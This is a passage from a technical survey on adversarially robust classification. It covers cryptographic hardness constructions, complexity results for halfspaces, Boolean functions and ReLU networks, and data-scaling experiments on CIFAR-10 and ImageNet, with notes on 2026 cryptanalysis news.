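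The inputs come from a linear code, the set of strings that satisfy a list of parity checks. Each check requires an even number of ones among certain positions. Class 0 consists of random codewords and class 1 of codewords with every bit flipped. From enough examples, Gaussian elimination recovers the code, so an ordinary learner can classify perfectly and generate new examples of both classes. The attacker flips a small random set of bits. A typical check involves about half the positions, so after the attack the check holds about half the time for either class. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient learner can classify the attacked inputs better than chance.

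The efficient robust classifier uses a trapdoor, a set of n sparse checks hidden among the ordinary ones. Each sparse check covers an odd number t of positions, where t is about √n/3, and no position appears in more than t of these checks. A codeword passes every sparse check, and flipping all its bits makes it fail every one because t is odd. The classifier outputs 0 if fewer than half of the sparse checks fail.

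For n = 3,600, the strings have 28,800 bits and each sparse check covers 19 positions. An attacker with 60 flips can change the outcome of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks, so at most 1,140 checks fail for class 0 and at least 2,460 fail for class 1. The task is not hard at this size, because a single Gaussian elimination on randomly chosen positions would reveal about a hundred of the sparse checks. Security comparable to a modern cipher's would require inputs with millions of bits.

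With a similar task and a larger budget, the efficient classifier disappears as well. If the code is random and the attacker can flip 10% of the bits, unlimited computation can still tell the classes apart. A stronger assumption, LPN with preprocessing, says that no trapdoor of reasonable size would let an efficient algorithm do so. The constructions compare as follows, for inputs of m bits:

| Task | Assumption | Flips an efficient classifier withstands | Flips an unlimited classifier withstands |
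|---|---|---|---|
| Blum–Blum–Shub generator | Quadratic residuosity | Any constant number | A constant share of m |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | One-way functions | m/8 | At least m/8 |
| Linear code with hidden sparse checks | LPN with few errors | Order √m | A constant share of m |
| Hard function with a code | None | No efficient classifier | At least m/8 |
| Random linear code | LPN with preprocessing | No efficient classifier at m/10 | m/10 |

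Degwekar and colleagues give a parallel pair of tasks based on learning with errors (LWE). These tasks use integers modulo q instead of bits, and the attacker can change every coordinate slightly instead of flipping bits, so the attacker's limit is an ℓ∞ distance.

### From hard tasks back to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose some classifier has at least 90% robust accuracy on a two-class task, but a single efficient attacker can keep every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy. Then one-way functions exist.

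1. Let P alter examples of both classes, which produces two new distributions.
2. The robust classifier tells them apart at least 90% of the time, so they are very different.
3. No efficient algorithm tells them apart more than 60% of the time, since otherwise it would be a learned classifier that beats P.
4. By a standard theorem, two distributions that are very different but look alike to every efficient algorithm yield a one-way function, provided that an efficient program can generate samples from both.

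The theorem applies whenever (2a − 1)² is larger than 2b − 1, where a is the robust classifier's accuracy and b is an accuracy that efficient learners cannot exceed. If a is 95%, for example, the theorem applies even if efficient learners reach 90%.

If anyone can generate fresh examples, as in the noisy-parity task, P provides a form of public-key encryption as well as a one-way function. The sender encrypts a bit by drawing an example whose class is that bit and letting P alter it, and the receiver decrypts it by applying the robust classifier. The scheme also requires somebody to create the task together with its robust classifier, which is not possible when nature supplies the task.

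Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because either efficient robust learning is possible or the task can be used to build new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if natural tasks such as image classification yielded public-key encryption. They therefore suggest the fourth explanation on the original list, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably find it, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

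The suggestion goes well beyond the theorem, which requires the attacker P to be universal, meaning that the same P works against every learned classifier without examining it. Projected gradient descent does not qualify, because it computes its changes from the network under attack. Even if attacks of that kind defeated every efficiently learned image classifier, this proof would not yield a one-way function, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether another proof would. For any time limit T, they can construct a universal attacker against all classifiers that run within T, but its running time grows with T, which is not good enough for cryptography.

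### Hardness that protects the classifier

Computational limits apply to attackers too. Robust error counts every altered input that would fool the classifier, even if no attacker could find it in a reasonable time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks on which counting these hard-to-find inputs makes the error much larger.

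The construction starts with any task and any accurate but vulnerable classifier h, and adds a digital signature to every input x. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce, but anyone with the matching verification key can check. Each input also includes its own verification key, encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x), and otherwise it rejects the input. Rejecting an altered input counts as a success.

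An efficient attacker who changes x would have to forge a signature for the new version, which is infeasible. Substituting a different verification key takes too many bit flips because the key is stored in an error-correcting code. An attacker with unlimited time can change x and try every possible signature until one is valid. Suppose that five flips in x are enough to fool h, the signature has 256 bits, and the encoded key can still be decoded after 1,250 flips. The unlimited attacker then needs at most 261 flips, while an efficient attacker fails even with 1,250.

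A second construction does not require the classifier to reject inputs. Each class 1 input contains many copies of a valid signature, and each class 0 input contains many copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can neither corrupt all the copies nor forge a valid one, so it almost never succeeds. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge one valid signature for every class 0 input, which raises the error to 50%.

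Garg and colleagues also proved that this kind of protection requires computational hardness. Given a trained classifier and a test example, the statement "some altered input within the budget fools the classifier" can be written as a logical formula. If an efficient program can generate the data, and unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then many of these formulas have solutions that no efficient algorithm finds. It is not known whether such a gap also implies that one-way functions exist.

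Garg and colleagues leave open whether similar protection is possible for natural problems, such as classifying photographs, where inputs carry no signatures. They cite an earlier theorem by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that rules it out for inputs with independent coordinates when the attacker is limited in how many coordinates it can change. Ordinary image networks don't appear to have it, since a few steps of gradient descent usually fool them. The possibility still matters for certification because a certificate covers attackers with unlimited computation. Certified robust accuracy can therefore understate how well a classifier withstands attackers with realistic computing power.

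### How firm the assumptions are in December 2026

A counting argument proves that hard functions like g exist, so g needs no assumption. Every other construction depends on a conjecture. AI systems produced several results about such conjectures in the second half of 2026.

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that finding a solution to a logical formula takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this does not make P equal to NP. One-way functions only require that inversion take more than polynomial time, so the refutation does not affect the task with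 pseudorandom functions. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, the algorithm is just an exhaustive search.

The refutation is more relevant to Garg and colleagues, whose short signatures rely on one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. It rules out such functions if their circuit size is linear in the input length. But signatures of similar length also follow from the weaker assumption that inversion takes time 2^(n^c) for some c > 0, which an algorithm only slightly faster than exponential does not contradict.

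In practice, the AES cipher often serves as a pseudorandom function. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The attack does not affect any system in use.

**Quadratic residuosity** is probably the least secure of the assumptions. A large quantum computer could factor N and so recover the trapdoor. For conventional computers, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours of a break of RSA, which also depends on factoring, were false. But on December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and valid discovery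 but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns factoring.

**Noisy parities.** When a constant fraction of the equations is wrong, the best algorithm that Degwekar and colleagues cite takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), only slightly faster than exponential. The task with sparse checks uses far fewer errors, so it is easier to break at any given size, though apparently still not in polynomial time. Researchers have studied the version with preprocessing less. Decoding with preprocessing is NP-hard in the worst case, but the task requires it to be hard on average.

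**Learning with errors (LWE).** On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, found by an internal Claude model. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. For lattices of fixed rank, the algorithm takes time n^(O(log n)), only slightly more than polynomial. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured versions of LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

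Degwekar and colleagues use unstructured LWE, which the algorithm does not attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), sees the other results Anthropic released as support for the security of unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) adds that Anthropic found no better conventional attack on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. The evidence that the LWE tasks are hard is therefore, if anything, stronger than it was in 2019.

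### Whether natural tasks look like these

The assumptions are mostly firm, so the larger doubt is how relevant the tasks are. Each task has an exact rule designed to look random to anyone without the key. Degwekar and colleagues consider the LPN and LWE tasks more natural, because the problem of decoding noisy codewords arises independently of robust classification. Decoding still has little in common with recognising objects in images.

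Real image classifiers also fail less completely than learners on the cryptographic tasks, where no efficient learner gets noticeably above chance once the attacker has removed the shortcut. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the best network of 2024 had an accuracy of 74% under attack. Most of what is needed to classify these images robustly is evidently learnable, so anyone who blames hardness for the remaining errors would have to explain why the rest is so much harder to learn.

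Human vision suggests that photographs have an efficient robust classifier, which is evidence against modelling them with constructions that have none. It does not show that such a classifier is easy to learn from labelled photographs alone, because people also benefit from evolution and years of visual experience. More direct evidence would come from hardness results for function classes not designed around a secret key, such as the Boolean concept classes that Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues study in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*.

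## Computational cost for halfspaces, Boolean functions and neural networks

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, call the cryptographic tasks artificial because they do not correspond to natural classes of classifiers. For standard classes, the computational cost depends largely on robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Montasser points out that bagging turns an efficient RERM algorithm for a class into an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting, provided that it calls the algorithm a moderate number of times. The agnostic setting also requires an efficient way to compute a classifier's robust loss. RERM is easy for linear classifiers when some classifier is perfectly robust, but it becomes NP-hard when the classifiers can also use products of two coordinates.

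### Linear classifiers

A halfspace labels an input x by the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the attacker move x by a distance of up to r. The product y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the answer is correct, and the worst change lowers it by r times the dual norm of w:

robust margin = y⟨w, x⟩ − r · ‖w‖*

The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all changes u of length 1 in the attack's norm. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of the absolute weights, and for ℓ2 attacks it is the Euclidean length of w. For example, if w = (3, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and r = 0.5, the score is 2.5. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by up to 0.5 × 4 = 2, and an ℓ2 attacker by up to 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58. The score stays positive in both cases, so the prediction is still correct.

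The formula removes the inner maximum from the training problem. Under ℓ∞ attacks, RERM in the realizable setting becomes a linear program:

find w and u with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − r·(u₁ + … + u_d) ≥ 1 for every example i, and −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every coordinate j

Standard solvers handle the robust problem for halfspaces in polynomial time, and it has only twice as many variables as the ordinary problem. For ℓ2 attacks, an ordinary support vector machine works because it already finds the halfspace with the largest Euclidean margin.

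*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends this to perturbation sets of almost any shape. If a halfspace gives every point of a set the same label, it also gives that label to every point between them, so one can assume that each perturbation set is convex. The ellipsoid method then finds a robust halfspace in polynomial time, using only a separation oracle. This is a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in the perturbation set or returns a flat boundary between the point and the set. An approximate oracle is also necessary, since anyone who can efficiently compute a halfspace's robust loss can build one.

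For distance-based attacks, a single call to RERM is enough, without a majority vote. The patterns of robust errors that halfspaces can make have a VC dimension of at most d + 1, the same as for ordinary errors. So when a perfectly robust halfspace exists, requiring robustness makes learning one barely harder.

### Wrong labels

Now suppose noise flips each label independently with probability η < ½. The hinge loss, the usual training loss for halfspaces, is zero on examples classified correctly with a large enough margin and grows linearly as misclassified examples get farther from the boundary. A halfspace that classifies the original examples correctly with large margins therefore gets large penalties on the flipped ones, so training with this loss discourages large margins.

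Montasser and colleagues correct for this by tilting the loss. With w scaled to have a dual norm of 1 and s = y⟨w, x⟩, the loss is

(1 − λ)(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r, and λ(1 − s/r) if s > r

where λ is slightly larger than η. A confident correct answer now earns a small credit, which on average just outweighs the penalties from flipped labels. With 10% noise and λ ≈ 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.18 for any input that lies more than r on the correct side of the boundary. It rises to 0.54 at a distance of r/2 and 0.9 at the boundary itself. Minimising the loss therefore pushes inputs out to distance r but hardly any further. The loss is convex, so a gradient method finds the minimum in polynomial time. The learned halfspace withstands attacks of radius (1 − c)r, for any fixed c > 0, with a robust error of at most η + ε on the noisy labels.

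If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, the problem is much harder, with or without an attacker. Even an ordinary learner that only has to beat chance slightly is then intractable in the worst case. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax the goal in two ways. The learner may settle for a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9r, and its robust error may be slightly larger than the best halfspace's, say by a factor of 1.1. Their algorithm uses an online learner, which updates its halfspace after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace is robust on every example it sees. The algorithm works as follows:

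1. Start with an empty list of examples.
2. Give the list to the online learner and get a halfspace.
3. Find all training examples on which this halfspace is not robust at the smaller radius. If there are none, return the halfspace. Otherwise, toss a coin and return it on heads.
4. On tails, add one of those examples to the list at random and go back to step 2, for at most M + 1 rounds.

Step 4 may pick an example with a misleading label. But if the current halfspace makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, the best one correctly classifies at least 1/11 of the examples the current one gets wrong. Each round, including its coin toss, therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/22, and a whole run succeeds with probability at least (1/22)^(M+1). About five million runs are enough to make success likely when M = 4, and about 10¹³⁶ are enough when M = 100.

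The norm matters because it determines M. With inputs scaled to length at most 1, M is of order 1/r² for ℓ2 attacks but order (log d)/r² for ℓ∞ attacks. The running times are

2^(O(1/r²)) · poly(d/ε) for ℓ2, and d^(O(1/r²)) · poly(1/ε) for ℓ∞

where poly stands for some polynomial. For r = 0.1 and d = 3,072, ignoring constants in the exponent, the first factors are about 10³⁰ and 10³⁴⁹. At the usual ℓ∞ budget for images, 8/255, the exponent 1/r² is about 1,000, so the guarantee has no practical value there.

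Diakonikolas and colleagues also argued that the ℓ∞ algorithm is nearly optimal among proper learners. They reduced Label Cover, the puzzle of choosing consistent labels for k variables, to a learning task with r of order 1/√k. Exhaustive search solves a puzzle of size n in time n^(O(k)), and a much faster learner would make it possible to solve the puzzle much faster too. To rule that out, they assumed the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which even telling satisfiable logical formulas from those far from satisfiable takes exponential time. This hypothesis is stronger than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of the latter that OpenAI announced in October 2026 would, if correct, remove the premise of the lower bound. The reduction from Label Cover does not depend on either hypothesis.

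These running times are not evidence that robustness requires more computation. For a fixed r, the ℓ2 algorithm runs in polynomial time, while ordinary agnostic learning, which is the case r = 0, is intractable. Robust learning is easier here because the learner's error is compared only with that of halfspaces whose boundaries are far from most of the data.

The lower bound also covers only proper learners. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) describes the exact complexity for improper learners as a challenging open problem. The 2025 algorithm of Lange and Vasilyan can output classifiers other than halfspaces, but it relies on well-behaved inputs. It first looks for a classifier whose predictions rarely change under random perturbations, with few points where they change very often. It then makes this classifier robust to adversarial perturbations.

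### Quadratic threshold functions

A quadratic threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial of degree 2, such as x₁x₂ − 3x₃² + x₁ − 1. Ordinary learning is still easy in the realizable setting, because the polynomial's value is linear in its coefficients and a linear program can find them. However, a polynomial over 3,072 coordinates has about 4.7 million coefficients.

An ℓ∞ attacker can choose the change to each coordinate separately when the function is linear. If the function includes products such as x₁x₂, the best change to x₁ depends on the change to x₂. Finding the best combination of changes to n coordinates is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

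A hard attack does not by itself make learning hard. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, observe that if the data consist of a single point, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. They therefore construct a set of about n² training points that leaves the learner almost no choice. Every quadratic threshold function that labels these points correctly must be close to

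p(x, z) = xᵀAx − z

where A is a matrix of their choosing with zeros on its diagonal. One of the points has x = 0 and z = 2r, where p is −2r and the correct label is −1. The attacker can lower z to r and set every coordinate of x to +r or −r, which raises the value to

r² · (largest value of sᵀAs over all vectors s of +1s and −1s) − r

This is negative exactly when the largest value is below 1/r. Deciding whether that holds is NP-hard, and an efficient robust learner would let us do it efficiently.

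Assuming NP ≠ RP, a version of P ≠ NP that also covers randomised algorithms, no efficient proper learner for quadratic threshold functions can guarantee a robust error below any fixed constant under ¼, even when some function in the class has zero robust error. The hardness comes from the robustness requirement, since the class is easy to learn without it and contains no hidden cryptographic key.

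Robust learning becomes efficient if the learner may accept a smaller radius. Awasthi and colleagues replace each coordinate of the attacker's change with a vector, which gives an efficiently solvable convex problem, and then use a random projection to turn the vectors back into numbers. The largest of n such random numbers is about √(2 log n) times the typical size (about 4 times for n = 3,072), so the attack they find may exceed the allowed size by a factor of that order. Training with this attack gives an efficient learner whose classifier is robust at a radius smaller than r by a factor of order √(log n). Under a somewhat stronger assumption, reducing the radius by a factor of less than some small power of log n is not enough to make learning efficient. As with halfspaces, the hardness results do not cover improper learners.

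### Boolean functions

Gourdeau and colleagues study functions of n bits and an attacker who can flip some of those bits. Most of their results use the true-label version of robust error, in which an altered input z counts as an error if f(z) differs from the correct label of z. The learner then has to know how the label changes on inputs that may never occur in the data.

For example, suppose that the label equals either the first bit or the second, and that these two bits are always the same in the data. The learner cannot determine which bit sets the label, however many examples it sees. After an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules give different labels, so any classifier is wrong under at least one of them. Its robust error, averaged over the two rules, is therefore at least 50%, although its standard error can be zero.

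Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to every class of Boolean functions except trivial ones, which contain a single function or two functions that disagree everywhere. For any other class, some distribution prevents robust learning from a polynomial number of examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computation. The result is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, which uses the original-label version. In that version, each candidate rule in the example has a robust error of 100%, because flipping its own bit always reverses its answer. Any learner therefore meets a guarantee to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

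Simple functions can be hard to learn in the true-label sense even on uniformly random inputs. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in some fixed set are 1. Consider two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bits in common:

- A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The chance that a million examples include even one with label 1 is about two in a million, so the learner cannot tell which conjunction is the right one.
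- About 56% of random inputs already have at least 20 of the second conjunction's bits set to 1. An attacker with 20 flips can set the rest, which makes the second conjunction true and almost always leaves the first one false.
- The two conjunctions therefore disagree somewhere within the attacker's reach for 56% of inputs, and any classifier has an average robust error of at least 28%.

In general, monotone conjunctions are not robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if the number of flips grows faster than log n, which is also a limit on data. This result depends on the definition of robust error, because in the original-label version the classifier that always answers 0 would have a robust error of about 10⁻¹² on this task. For parities, the original-label version is the harder one. Two different parities disagree on at least half the data when inputs are uniform, so a proper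 learner with a small standard error has found the correct parity and is perfectly robust in the true-label sense. In the original-label sense, its robust error is 100%, because flipping one relevant bit always changes the value of a parity.

Conjunctions are efficiently learnable if the adversary can flip at most O(log n) bits. So are decision lists, which are chains of rules such as "if this bit is 1, answer 0; otherwise, if that bit is 0, answer 1". The result also covers some richer lists whose conditions combine several bits. The inputs need not be uniformly distributed, but flipping one bit must change an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

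The proof uses an ordinary learner but requires it to reach a very small standard error. Two lists that differ within their first m rules disagree on at least a 2^(−2m) share of uniform inputs, so an error below that share guarantees that the learner has the first m rules right. To exploit a later rule, the attacker must produce an input that meets none of the first m conditions. A random input meets about half of them, and flipping a few bits rarely makes all of those conditions fail. Calling this "efficient" is generous, because with 1,000 bits, about seven flips and a target robust error of 5%, the argument needs m of about 59 and a standard error below 10⁻³⁵.

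Gourdeau and colleagues also give a short proof that robust learning can be computationally hard, which holds for both versions of robust error. It starts from any class that is hard to learn on average:

1. Copy every bit of the input 2k + 1 times and add the correct label as a final bit. For 100 bits and k = 10, the new input has 2,101 bits.
2. An ordinary learner only has to read the final bit.
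3. A robust classifier exists. It takes a majority vote within each block of copies, which undoes any k flips, and applies the original function to the result.
4. Suppose that an efficient learner could find a robust classifier. To label a new input of the original task, copy its bits, add a final 0 and apply this classifier. It must answer correctly, because an attacker could have set the final bit to 0.

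The original class would then be easy to learn, which contradicts the assumption. Such a class exists if one-way functions exist. The number of examples a robust learner needs does not depend on k, so the difficulty is purely computational. But the difficulty again comes from an ordinary learning problem with its shortcut removed, and the proof does not show that conjunctions or decision lists are computationally hard to learn robustly.

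### Attacking and training neural networks

For neural networks with ReLU activations, Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, classify the problems of the attacker and the defender by their worst-case complexity:

| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Is there a z in U(x) that changes the network's answer? | NP-complete |
| Verification | Does every z in U(x) leave the answer unchanged? | coNP-complete |
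| Robust training at one input | Are there permitted parameters θ such that every z in U(x) leaves the answer unchanged? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. The coNP-complete problems are the NP-complete problems with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged. Σ₂ᴾ is the next level up in a series of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy. It contains the problems that would be in NP if every NP problem could be solved in a single step. Most complexity theorists believe that each level is strictly harder than the one below.

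Attacking a ReLU network is computationally hard because such a network can compute any logical formula. For bits a, b and c, "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). The attacker's change to each coordinate can encode one bit, so the attacker can change the network's answer exactly when some choice of bits satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem.

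In robust training, the defender must find parameters θ that work for every perturbation z, while an attacker needs to find only one z that succeeds. If θ and z have 20 bits each, exhaustive search takes about a million network evaluations to find an attack and about a trillion to find robust parameters. Even with a perfect attack program, the defender would still have up to a million parameter settings to test. An attack is also easier to check, since one evaluation confirms that an adversarial example works, while confirming that parameters are robust means solving the coNP-complete verification problem.

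Awasthi and colleagues observed that a network that always gives the same answer is robust at any single input. This does not contradict Marro and Lombardi's theorem, because the theorem makes the set of permitted parameters part of the problem. In the proof, the parameters represent the variables of a formula, and the network is built to evaluate that formula. The theorem therefore does not apply to a single input and a standard network whose weights can all vary freely, since such a network can be set to give a constant answer.

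### Whether worst-case hardness explains weak defences

Marro and Lombardi think the difference between the two levels is one reason new attacks have so often broken published defences. Their results describe the worst case, but they note that formulas with both "exists" and "for all" are also much harder than ordinary satisfiability problems in practice, and they expect the same of robust training.

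By the same argument, training should also fail in cases where it succeeds. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that fitting a network of three threshold units to data is NP-complete, yet gradient descent routinely fits networks with billions of weights. Worst-case hardness means that some instances are hard, and those that come from photographs may not be among them.

Attacks usually succeed even though finding an adversarial example is an NP-complete problem. Marro and Lombardi computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best result from seven standard attacks overestimated this distance by 2% to 5% on average. A single attack can do worse. Awasthi and colleagues tested an attack based on their convex method on a two-layer MNIST network, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. It succeeded on 244 of 800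 images for which projected gradient descent had failed, but it took about 200 seconds per attempt.

The asymmetry also depends on when the defence operates. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that runs an exact attack on every input to check whether an adversarial example lies nearby. Running this defence is NP-hard and takes a lot of computation for every prediction, but fooling it with a change larger than the radius it checks is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, so the attacker now has the harder problem.

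Errors on the training images are a better guide to whether computation limits robust training. If RERM were intractable in practice, adversarial training would fail on the images it trains on. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, the network that Uesato and colleagues cite failed mainly on new images, which the hardness of RERM cannot explain. The hardness of RERM might contribute at larger budgets, since Dai and colleagues found high robust error even on training images where the floor on that error was near zero. Either gradient descent failed to find good weights, or the network was too small for such weights to exist.

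## Data and compute measured on image classifiers

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The network classified nearly all of its 50,000 training images correctly under attack. On test images, its standard accuracy was 87% but its robust accuracy was only 47%, which was still the best published figure at the time. The same procedure on MNIST gave about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. A shortage of data would produce a gap like the one on CIFAR-10, and observing that gap led Schmidt and colleagues to their theorem on Gaussian classes.

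### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues then varied the number of training images by training networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tested each network against projected gradient descent with 20 steps. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so that the curves would depend as little as possible on any one network.

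On all three datasets, classifiers needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. The difference is clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images, including its supplementary set. There, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

On MNIST, networks needed far fewer images to become robust when Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with two fixed thresholding filters, although the original network could have learned the same filters by itself. One filter outputs max(0, x − ε) for a pixel of brightness x, so it still outputs 0 if an attacker raises a black pixel by up to ε. At ε = 0.1, the fixed layer gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness even with ordinary training.

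### The best scores as of 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two refined versions of projected gradient descent. The table, based on the comparison in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), lists the most robust network in each RobustBench category as of July 2026. The last column gives the best standard accuracy of any network, robust or not.

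| Dataset | Attack budget | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same network | Best standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and better results may exist elsewhere.

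Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 robust networks for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered images, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate. The difference was 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match.

### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert repeated the subsampling experiment, measuring certified robust accuracy. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers guarantee that the vector of class scores never moves further than the input does. If an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance ε, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·ε. They allowed ε up to 36/255, or about 0.14, so a prediction cannot change if the correct class scores more than 0.2 above every other class.

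Training ran longer on smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. On MNIST, accuracy leveled off as it approached 100%, and on CIFAR-100 it started near chance level and at first stayed almost flat, so the steady gain on CIFAR-10 is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

Extra computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and its effect faded as training went on. Fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones after long training. Convolution helps greatly in ordinary image classification because it assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears, but that assumption seems to contribute little to certified robustness.

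Prach and Lampert offer an intuition for why each doubling of the training set gives a constant gain. If the answer for a test image depends on its ten nearest training images, the n-th training image has about a 10/n chance of entering that group. Going from n images to 2n therefore brings in about 10 · ln 2, or seven, new ones, however large n is.

With all 50,000 images, the paper's convolutional network reached 62%. If the line continued, reaching 90% would take about 2.4 million images, and more if the curve flattens first. Results with generated images suggest that it does flatten. The best network of this type cited in the paper used a million generated images in addition to the originals and reached 78.1%, but the line predicts about 84%. In the paper's own experiments, the gains from generated images also shrank when the network stayed the same size.

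The networks easily fit the training set. A fully connected network trained for 3,000 passes, without the usual random cropping and flipping, had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at a distance of 1, seven times the usual budget. Its accuracy on test images was far lower at every distance. The architecture does not prevent generalization either. By changing one setting in the loss function, Prach and Lampert trained the same architecture to 93.2% standard accuracy with no certified robustness, or to 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified robust accuracy.

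### Small features in CIFAR-10

In the hypercube task, an ordinary learner relies on a feature too small for a robust learner to use. To look for such features in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert computed the dataset's principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some of the 3,072 components from every image and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left.

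| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Removing the first 512 components leaves only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still classifies 85% of test images correctly. The robust network does no better than chance, because the remaining differences between images are small enough for the attacker to erase. The task in the last row is the closest to the hypercube task. Its large features generalize poorly and its small ones well, so an ordinary learner reaches 86% accuracy and a robust one 35%.

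But these small features account for little of the gap on the full dataset. With only the first 512 components of each image, the ordinary network loses three points and the robust one loses one, which leaves them 30 points apart. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie within the large components, which may also contain fragile features that dividing by variance cannot separate out.

### Robust overfitting and generated images

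Schmidt and colleagues note that well-tuned convolutional networks rarely overfit much on standard image datasets. Adversarial training, however, can cause robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri's summary, if adversarial training continues long enough, the robust loss on the training images keeps falling while robustness on new images gets worse. A common precaution is to test the network under attack on held-out images after every pass through the training data and keep the best version.

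Another remedy is to avoid repeating images. Diffusion models and similar generators can produce any number of new CIFAR-10-style images. Earlier work trained on up to 50 million of them and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a modified architecture then raised the record to 71.1%. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different generated images, repeating some for a total of 500 million training examples. They mixed in one original image for every seven generated ones and reached 73.7%. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, which also beat the earlier record.

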